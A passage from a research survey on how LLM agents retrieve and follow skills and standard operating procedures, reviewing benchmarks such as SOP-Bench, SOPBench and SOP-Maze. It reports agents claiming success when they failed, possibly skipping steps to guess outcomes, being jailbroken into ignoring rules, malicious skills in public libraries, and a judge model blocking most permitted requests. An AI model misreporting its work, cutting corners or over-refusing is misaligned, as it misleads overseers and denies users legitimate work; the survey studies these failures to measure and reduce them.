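### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Requests to measure the acidity of water and of soil are similar but need different procedures. The right procedure can also depend on something the request leaves out, such as the cause of a fault or the model of a machine. In an example from Lin and colleagues, "system overheat" can call for entirely different SOPs depending on the cause.

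Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, tested skill retrieval at Praetorian, a security company with 690 skills. Their search engine, which combined keywords with embeddings, put the right skill in the top five results for 73.5% of 117 requests. For requests that described a symptom instead of naming the skill, the figure was 62.8%.

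The same search engine had scored 94.6% on an earlier set of 37 test queries, but the people who wrote those queries were reading the library at the time and reused the wording of its descriptions. Keyword search alone also scored 94.6% on those queries, but only 50.4% on the more realistic ones.

SOPRAG, the system that Lin and colleagues built for industrial SOPs, tries to look past the wording. A language model extracts three graphs from the SOPs. One links equipment, alarm codes and measurements to the SOPs that cover them, another links symptoms to causes and remedies, and the third holds the order of the steps. Each SOP then gets the score

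R = λs + (1 − λ)(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃)

Here, s is the similarity between the request and the SOP's title and summary, r₁ to r₃ are the SOP's scores on the equipment, cause and step graphs, and λ sets the balance between the similarity and the graph scores. Another model call sets the weights w₁ to w₃ based on the request. It gives equipment more weight when the request names an alarm code, and causes more weight when the question is why something happened.

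Suppose an operator asks why a cooling system is overheating and mentions a drop in water flow. The library has one SOP for a blocked pump and one for a failed fan, with similarity scores of 0.80 and 0.82, so an ordinary search ranks the fan SOP first. Because of the drop in water flow, the pump SOP scores 0.9 on the causal graph and the fan SOP 0.3. Both score 0.5 on the other two graphs. With λ at 0.5, a weight of 0.7 on the causal graph, and weights of 0.2 and 0.1 on the others, the pump SOP totals 0.79 and the fan SOP 0.59.

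Lin and colleagues tested this on 800 SOPs and 1,000 questions. The table shows how often the top result was the right one.

| Search method | Data centre | Liquid cooling | Building management | Airline services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 28% | 45% | 58% | 58% |
| Embeddings | 30% | 38% | 63% | 67% |
| GraphRAG, a general graph method | 16% | 14% | 10% | 26% |
| SOPRAG | 40% | 46% | 63% | 64% |

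SOPRAG helped most in the data centre, but its top result there was wrong six times in ten. Plain embeddings did slightly better than SOPRAG for airline services. A language model wrote the test questions from the SOPs, so they may echo the SOPs' wording, as Praetorian's first test set did. Real operators would probably get worse results from all of these methods.

Kolluru and Sportsman tried a graph too, with links such as "requires" and "feeds into", but it made their search worse. With room for six candidates, the search engine alone found the right skill 74.4% of the time. Keeping its top result and filling the other places from the graph reduced this to 63.2%. The model that wrote the links had considered only pairs of skills with similar descriptions, so 98.6% of the linked pairs were ones the embeddings had already connected. SOPRAG's graphs contain details from the body of each SOP,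 which may be why they did better.

### When combining searches makes them worse

*PRAXIS* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) describes biology agents that search a library of past cases by text, topic tags and the software used. The paper tests this search by removing each of 110 cases in turn and looking for related cases among the rest. Keyword search placed 64.6% of the related cases in its top ten. Merging the three searches with equal weight reduced this to 36.0%.

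A common way to merge rankings can demote the best match. It scores each case 1/(60 + its rank) in each search and adds the scores. A case that ranks 1st by text but 60th by both tags and software scores about 0.033, while one that ranks 10th in all three scores 0.043. The second case ranks higher in the merged list even if only the text search is reliable for that request.

The most reliable search method also differed by field. Keyword search found 83.3% of the related cases in cryo-electron microscopy, which has a distinctive vocabulary. In omics, the large-scale study of genes and other molecules, matching cases by software found all the related ones. PRAXIS therefore chooses a search method to suit the field, which raised the overall share of related cases found to 68.3%.

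This test is easier than finding a usable procedure because it counted any case from the same field as related. It also doesn't show that combining searches is generally bad, since at Praetorian, keywords and embeddings together worked far better than keywords alone.

A case that resembles the request can also lead the agent to the wrong method. PRAXIS therefore stores negative cases, which record methods that failed and when a method shouldn't be reused. In one example, an agent without this memory planned to screen drugs against a cancer protein with a single docking program, which predicts how molecules fit together. The plan overlooked a mutation that causes drug resistance. With the full memory, the agent added a second program and noted that results for the normal protein don't apply to the mutant.

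Across 55 tasks, 58.2% of the plans were unsafe when the agent had no memory, 54.5% with ordinary cases, 36.4% with negative cases added, and 21.8% with the full set of cases, rules and skills. The drop from 54.5% to 36.4% could be chance, but the overall drop from 58.2% to 21.8% is too large for that. However, software judged the plans largely by looking for particular words, so an agent that repeated a warning from its memory could score well without understanding it.

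### Procedures that models write from experience

Experts can't write entries for every task, so several groups have models practise first and then write the entries. Skills written this way have done better than those models wrote for SkillsBench before attempting the tasks, but the results are uneven.

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models attempted tasks in five areas. Five models each read the records of those attempts, listed what had worked or failed, and condensed the lists into a skill. The model that had made the attempts then used the skill on new tasks. Across the 150 combinations of attempting model, skill-writing model and area, results improved in 75% and got worse or, in one case, stayed the same in 25%. Results got worse in 13% of combinations for spreadsheets and for software repairs, but in 47% for ALFWorld, a game of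 household chores.

Strong models didn't always write the best skills. GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points on spreadsheets with a skill from the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 4.3 with one it wrote itself. The biggest loss in the experiment was 5.7 points, when Qwen3.5-9B searched the web with a skill from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the other losses were under two points, so some are probably noise.

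Practice on Galaxy, the platform for biological workflows, also gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues had agents practise on 26 tasks and checked each stage of their work, from importing a workflow to the biology of the result. The agents turned the records of this work into a library of 26 tactics files. The main comparison was with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites one general instruction. Scores run from 0 to 1.

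| Workflow length | Test tasks | One instruction (GEPA) | Library of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0.842 | 0.775 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.698 | 0.657 |
| Long | 10 | 0.306 | 0.318 |
| Very long | 10 | 0.309 | 0.392 |
| All | 35 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

The library scored lower than the competing method on the shorter workflows and clearly higher only on the longest. Yang and colleagues credit that advantage mainly to more accurate biology, but under their scoring formula about two-thirds of it came from completing more of the workflow. Overall, the two methods scored nearly the same, and the library used about a quarter more tokens per task. The library outscored several other methods by wider margins, but those comparisons rely on estimates converted from a smaller test.

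In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) report more consistent gains. They work for Zep AI, which sells the service they tested. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted each task. The service compiled skills from the model's verified successes, and three cheaper models then tried the same tasks. Pass rates rose in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

The averages include tasks on which agents did worse with skills. In the comparison with the largest gain, GPT-6 Luna passed 108 attempts with skills that it had failed without them, but failed 25 that it had passed. On a set of 625 office and administration tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its lowest reasoning level, did better with skills on 156 and worse on 70.

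The cheaper models repeated tasks that the teacher had already attempted, so these tests measure reuse more than general know-how. The average gain was 17.0 points on banking tasks that Claude had solved in all four attempts, but only 0.6 on those it had never solved. The skills also contained the names of some banking tools, which include numbers that an agent can't guess. Reuse may be exactly what a company needs for recurring work, but these tests provide little evidence about new work.

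Chalef and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on new ALFWorld tasks with skills it had learned in other rooms. The skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%, but the prompt always contained the same worked example, even when the task was a different chore. With an example of the right chore and no skills, the model succeeded 74.6% of the time, about as often as it had with the whole skill library and the fixed example. Adding the skills to the matching example raised the rate by another 8.2 points.

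### Wrong and outdated procedures

An agent can lose most of the benefit of a skill if the skill is faulty. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote useful and faulty versions of the same skills, and a second model used them on 30 AppWorld tasks. The second model succeeded 40.0% of the time with the useful versions, 20.0% with the faulty ones and 23.0% with no skills. The drop from 23.0% to 20.0% is small and the data don't allow a significance test, but the gap between the useful and faulty versions is large.

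Correct, relevant skills also cause failures. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined 125 failures caused by skills and found only two in which the skill didn't apply to the task. In 86, a relevant skill led the agent to do part of the task wrongly, often because the agent treated a default or an example as a requirement. In one spreadsheet task, the agent entered a bare ratio instead of the percentage the task called for. Better search would prevent few of these failures. The study recommends that skill authors separate requirements from examples and defaults.

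Procedures also go out of date. According to *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), skills reduced software set-up failures from 5.3% of recorded failures to 0.2%, but did little to correct a wrong algorithm. The set-up details that make skills useful, such as version numbers and web addresses, are also the ones most likely to change.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, checked 49 real skills and found that 22 contained at least one outdated assumption. Their monitor, SkillGuard, first identifies the details a skill depends on. For example, a changed version number may break the procedure if it is in an installation command, but can be harmless in a comment. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed, while a simpler monitor that checked every detail raised them in 40% of such cases.

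Among real skills, SkillGuard flagged 12 of the 22 outdated ones and missed the other ten, partly because some assumptions can be tested only by running the procedure. It also flagged two skills that seemed current, but reviewers later decided that those were outdated too.

A model told only that a skill was out of date repaired it 10% of the time, compared with 78% when it was also told which assumption had failed and where it appeared in the text. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the skill worked. All three attempts to repair a changed login method failed, since these repairs require new steps as well as a new value.

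The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that almost no system retests a stored procedure when an agent reuses it.

### How libraries vet their entries

Reading a skill is a poor way to judge how well it will work. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the skills' actual performance differed by at least five points, it chose the better one only 15.8% of the time, tending to prefer well-written skills that worked less well.

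Its accuracy rose to 73.8% with three criteria: whether the skill explains how failures happen, gives specific actions, and lists risky actions to avoid. These criteria came from the same experiment, so that figure is probably optimistic for new skills. But adding them to the instructions for writing skills improved results in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average. Adding generic criteria such as clarity and tone lowered results by 0.59 points.

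Zep's service checks the evidence behind each entry. A new skill needs at least one success that a tool, person or outside system has confirmed, because an agent may report success when it has failed. Each claim must cite a recorded event, and a second model checks whether the event supports it. The service keeps old versions and ranks skills in searches partly by the weight

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

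where n is the number of separate successes behind the skill, s is the number of successes in t later uses with confirmed outcomes, and k sets how much the starting estimate counts. If k is 4, a skill based on one success starts at 0.5. After one success in four uses, it drops to 0.375. A good skill that agents use mainly on hard tasks would also drop, so the weight can't prove that a skill is at fault.

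By default, the service admits skills without human approval and without running them first. A customer can require either human approval or a test in the customer's own software.

Entries need vetting even after they join the library, because repeated edits can spoil a good one. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes rules that shifted towards the most recent case, skills that filled up with incidental details, and updates that overwrote useful instructions. As a remedy, it links each rule to the cases behind it, so that the model making an edit can see what the rule was for.

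Public libraries also contain malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380, about one in 600, and the platforms removed all of them after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) later found 400 across seven public registries, including 262 in the three that already had security checks.

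## Agents that have the procedure and still depart from it

An agent may not carry out a procedure even when the right one is in its prompt. In Microsoft's tests of StepFly, the ReAct baseline had the same troubleshooting guides as StepFly but often stopped partway. Two benchmarks measure how often agents fail like this. Amazon's SOP-Bench covers industrial procedures, while the similarly named SOPBench covers customer service and includes requests that the agent should refuse.

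### How Amazon made SOP-Bench

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,411 tasks based on 13 SOPs, with 122 tools. The SOPs cover 12 kinds of work, from registering patients to classifying dangerous goods. Experts drafted each SOP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then revised it, defined the data fields, generated the test cases and wrote the tools. Experts checked the output of each stage and ran the code. The tools return stored answers instead of contacting real systems, so every agent gets the same data.

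To imitate real paperwork, the team added irrelevant details, ambiguous instructions and, for some SOPs, tools that resemble the ones the agent needs. In an earlier account of the benchmark, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) describe a larger role for the model. They call the SOPs synthetic and print a prompt that has the model write a whole SOP from a title and some context. In the prompt, they request "advanced industry jargon" and ways to make each section more complex. Some of the benchmark's difficulty may therefore come from the model's writing rather than the work itself.

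### Registering a patient

The patient-intake SOP is one of the easier ones. In outline, the agent has to:

1. Verify the patient's insurance.
2. Verify the patient's prescription cover.
3. Add up a lifestyle score from smoking (0 to 2), drinking (0 to 3) and exercise (−1 to 2).
4. Assess clinical risk from past operations and chronic conditions.
5. Register the patient if both kinds of cover are valid, the risk levels are acceptable and the patient's pharmacy is in the network.

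One sample patient smokes, drinks moderately and exercises once or twice a week, for a score of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The SOP doesn't specify whether 5 is low, medium or high, or which levels are acceptable. The sample data lists this patient as medium risk, and the registration succeeds. Another patient scores only 3 but is listed as high risk, presumably for clinical reasons. The agent therefore has to get the risk levels from the tools. An agent that adds up the score correctly but picks the level itself has invented an input for step 5, and no tool will report an error.

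Real procedures have similar gaps. Amazon Science's article on the SOP-Bench benchmark shows part of a clinic's intake procedure that requires staff to verify insurance twice without explaining how or why. An experienced clerk knows that the first check confirms coverage with the insurer and the second confirms that the clinic's own records are right. An agent could easily mistake the second check for a duplicate and skip it.

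### Results by procedure

Nandi and colleagues tested 11 models with two simple agents. The function-calling agent requests tools through the model's built-in format, for up to 10 rounds. The ReAct agent writes down a thought before each call, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the best result from any model alongside the pass rates for Claude 4 Opus, which had the highest average with both agents.

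| SOP | Tools | Function-calling agent | ReAct agent | Best of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 6 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting sellers' emails | 4 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Referral fraud, simple version | 3 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Referral fraud, complex version | 6 | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Video classification | 25 | 79% | 94% | 95% |
| Dangerous goods | 5 | 73% | 83% | 87% |
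| Warehouse inspection | 12 | 56% | 65% | 69% |
| Fake web traffic | 6 | 79% | 60% | 86% |
| Customer service | 10 | 56% | 56% | 79% |
| Video annotation | 26 | 37% | 38% | 58% |
| Business verification | 8 | 43% | 31% | 58% |
| Content flagging | 4 | 36% | 27% | 60% |

Claude 4 Opus marked at least 99% of the tasks in every SOP as complete, so nearly all of its failures were finished runs with a wrong answer, which a user could easily accept.

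Having many tools to choose from can cause such failures. When the researchers removed 20 irrelevant tools from the video-annotation task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 20.8% to 37%. But it still failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks with only the six tools it needed. Content flagging has just four tools and was even harder for Claude 4 Opus. In that task, the agent combines scores for the user's trustworthiness, the severity of the content and the chance that the user is a bot. The SOP leaves some thresholds open to interpretation, so some answers marked wrong may follow another reasonable reading of it.

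The same model can also follow a procedure in one agent and fail to follow it in another. On aircraft inspection, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 97% of tasks with the ReAct agent and 23% with the function-calling agent. On fake web traffic, it passed 12% with the ReAct agent and 35% with the function-calling agent.

One of the benchmark's main findings is that newer models can do worse. With the ReAct agent, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 68.3% and the older Claude 4 Opus 72.4%, but the score on fake web traffic alone accounts for nine-tenths of this difference. With function calling, the two models were less than two points apart. The results are a good reason to test a new model before switching to it, but weak evidence that newer models follow procedures less well in general.

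SOP-Bench scores only the final output, so an agent can skip steps and still pass. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average of all the models but the best result on video annotation, where it took about three seconds per task. Claude 4 Opus took over a minute and scored 20 points lower. Three seconds is very little time for the eight steps in the SOP. The ReAct agent has to call only one tool before it answers, so a model could skip most of the procedure and guess a common outcome. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether this happened.

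### SOPBench and requests the agent should refuse

SOPBench, released in March 2025, checks an agent's actions as well as its final answer. It covers seven services, including a bank, a hotel and a library, with 167 functions and over 900 test cases. Its procedures are written as code, which the benchmark converts into a graph linking each action to the conditions and functions it depends on. The agent reads the same rules in ordinary English, and the benchmark uses the original code to check what the agent does.

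Suppose a bank allows a transfer only if the customer has logged in and has enough money. In the graph, *transfer* depends on both conditions, and the second condition depends on a call that looks up the balance. If the customer wants to send $200 and has $500, the agent should log the customer in, look up the balance and make the transfer. If the account holds only $100, the agent should make the same checks and then refuse. A program can mark both cases without a person or a language model judging them.

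Both kinds of request are necessary. An agent that refuses everything never breaks a rule, and one that agrees to everything completes every permitted request. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which uses SOPBench to test safeguards, therefore reports two scores:

success = permitted requests completed / all permitted requests

safety = forbidden requests blocked / all forbidden requests

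The original SOPBench tests covered 18 models. Reasoning models such as o4-mini did best, several other strong models passed only 30–50% of the tasks, and small models did much worse. Users could also easily make agents ignore the rules with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override a model's instructions.

### Branching procedures in SOP-Maze

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how models go wrong when following a procedure. Its 397 tasks are built from 23 procedures in use at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, with an average length of about 5,000 tokens. The model has no tools and usually has to read a conversation, find the right place in the procedure and give the answer it prescribes.

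Some of the procedures are wide, with few levels but an average of 58 possible endpoints. For example, a complaint might belong to any of dozens of categories. Others are deep, with long chains of steps that depend on earlier ones, as in a call to arrange a restaurant booking.

The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode, scored 46 out of 100. A wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.2 points, so a model that is always wrong can score 20. DeepSeek got 132 of the 397 tasks right, or 33%. It scored 64 on deep procedures and 32 on wide ones, which is roughly 55% and 15% correct without the points for formatting.

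About two-thirds of DeepSeek's wrong answers involved taking the wrong branch or jumping to a step out of order, which Wang and colleagues call route blindness. On deep procedures, models often wrongly concluded that the conversation had already met a step's conditions, and moved on. They also overlooked exceptions. When a procedure gave step 9 priority over step 3 if both applied, models tended to choose step 3.

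Other mistakes came from misreading the customer. One customer threatened to complain but later decided not to, and models still recorded a complaint. Another said "yes" while driving, but the transcript mixed the word with instructions from the car's navigation system, and models missed it.

The tasks are harder than everyday work because the researchers chose inputs that reflected problems the company's staff had run into when using language models. They are also long, and in a later version Wang and colleagues count 3,422 subtasks across the 397 tasks, an average of between eight and nine each. If every subtask must be right and mistakes are independent, a model that gets 88% of subtasks right will complete only about a third of the tasks.

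### Five kinds of departure

These tests, together with the ones in earlier sections, suggest five ways an agent departs from a procedure it has been given.

| Departure | Example |
|---|---|
| Skipped step | Treating the second insurance check as a duplicate |
| Wrong branch | Following step 3 when step 9 takes priority |
| Invented input | Choosing a patient's risk level without asking the tool |
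| Wrong tool | Using one of 20 irrelevant video tools |
| Giving way to the user | Approving a forbidden transfer because the customer insists |

The same wrong result can have different causes. If an agent registers a patient whose insurance has lapsed, it may have skipped the check, called the wrong tool, or believed the patient's assurance that the policy was still valid. SOP-Bench would score all three the same. To fix the problem, a hospital would need the record of the agent's tool calls.

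Stronger models have made some of these departures much rarer. *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) tested an agent for sellers on Flipkart, an Indian online shop. One of its SOPs is for sellers whose product listing has disappeared from the site. The agent checks the seller's account, asks for the listing's ID, looks up its status and, if the listing is blocked, finds out why and whether the seller can reactivate it. GPT-3.5 chose the right next step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 97.8%. An average session has five or six steps, so at 97.8% nearly nine in ten sessions would have no mistakes if the mistakes were independent.

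Explicit branches also cause agents less trouble than they used to. The complex fraud SOP has 28 steps and 12 decision points, and nearly every Claude 4 and 4.5 configuration passed at least 89% of its tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B each passed 52.5% on the simple version, but fell to 6% and 8.5% on the complex one. Claude 4 Opus kept its accuracy on the complex version but took a third to a half longer.

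Agents still struggle to choose among many similar tools or branches and to apply rules that need interpretation. The newest model in the published SOP-Bench results is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the models of late 2026 may do better at both. Some newer models still skip steps, though. In Lim and colleagues' banking tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally skipped the identity check, which a bank with thousands of customers a day could not accept.

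*SupChain-Bench* (2026), a test of supply-chain work, also found large differences in how reliably models carry out SOPs. An agent that had no SOP and wrote its own procedures used tools the most consistently. This is surprising, given how little self-written skills helped on SkillsBench. It may mean that a model can work out the order of some tool calls from the tools themselves, but it is no reason to expect that a model could work out a company's rules about refunds or credit limits.

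### Reminders, reviewers and coded rules

The simplest remedy is to show the agent only the part of the procedure it needs. Wang and colleagues tested this by simplifying the question, then simplifying the SOP, then removing the SOP and asking directly about one rule. On a task about how long customers waited for a reply, Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time with the full question, over 60% with the simpler one, and 90% with the direct question. So the model could do the arithmetic but often failed to do it within a long procedure.

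In this experiment, however, a person had already picked out the relevant rule. In actual use, the agent or a program has to do that. Simplification also hardly helped with sarcasm, where accuracy levelled off at about 70%.

Asking the model to check its answer helped with the remaining mistakes in the waiting-time task. All three models tested gave the right answer when the researchers asked whether the chosen part of the conversation met the definition of a late reply. That question pointed to the mistake, so a general request to check everything might not have worked as well.

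A program can keep track of where the agent is in the procedure. Kulkarni's system records every action, its result and whether it succeeded, and one model call uses this record and the SOP to choose the next step. If the shop's database rejects a listing ID, the agent asks the seller for it again. If the agent repeats the same action more than twice, the code ends the session. Kulkarni didn't test the agent without this record, so we don't know how much it helps. StepFly provides stronger evidence, because its code follows the steps of each guide and it did much better than the ReAct agent given the same guides.

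*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* compares three ways to enforce a procedure. Researchers put the SOP in the prompt, had a second language model judge every call against it, or wrote the rules as contracts that ordinary code checks. These are the results for SOPBench's bank:

| Safeguard | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no SOP | 70% | 65% |
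| SOP in the prompt | 58% | 100% |
| Second model judges each call | 42% | 100% |
| Contracts checked by code | 70% | 100% |

With the SOP, the agent carried out no forbidden requests, but it also completed fewer of the permitted ones. If more than about three-quarters of requests are permitted, the agent handles more requests correctly without the SOP. A bank would still want the SOP, because a forbidden transfer usually costs more than a wrongly refused one.

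Across all seven services, the second model blocked 98% of forbidden requests but let the agent complete only 24% of permitted ones. A model that judges every call can make a mistake on each one. If a task takes five calls and the model wrongly blocks one call in four, only about 24% of tasks will finish without a wrongly blocked call.

The contracts avoided this problem and cost less to run, since they need neither a longer prompt nor a second model. However, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also describes a case in which the score fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't retry after a message about a blocked call, though it could have. In PowerDAG, by contrast, GPT-5.5 usually recovered from blocked calls. SOPBench's rules are also unusually easy to turn into contracts because they start as code, whereas someone would have to decide what Amazon's content-flagging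 thresholds mean before code could enforce them.

### When an expert would make an exception

Refusing a permitted request is a mistake in applying the procedure. An agent can also apply a procedure correctly when an expert would set it aside. Suppose a patient's insurance comes back as invalid because the card on file is last year's. The intake SOP requires valid insurance, so an agent that follows it will reject the registration, while an experienced clerk would ask to see the new card.

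None of these three benchmarks can detect this failure, because the correct answer is always the one the SOP prescribes. In SOP-Bench, an agent would pass if it rejected the patient and fail if it stopped to ask for the new card. Wang and colleagues worked with the staff who use Meituan's procedures to resolve contradictions in them, so that every task had a single answer. That makes the scoring reliable but removes cases where a person would have to use judgement.

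*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* found some evidence of excessive compliance, where agents treated a skill's defaults and examples as requirements. Stricter enforcement would make this worse. For example, a contract that blocks registration without valid insurance would also block it in an emergency, unless the contract included an exception for emergencies.

A procedure can instead include a way to pass unusual cases to a person. In SOP-Bench, the complex fraud SOP allows a manual review, and the business-verification SOP ends with the agent either approving a company or escalating the case. But agents may not use this option well. Claude 4 Opus, run as a ReAct agent, passed only 31% of the business-verification tasks, although choosing between the two outcomes at random would be right about half the time. Either the agent tended to make the wrong choice, or the scoring also required other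 details to match. A company would need to know which, because a wrong choice either wastes staff time on an unnecessary review or approves a business that a person should have checked.
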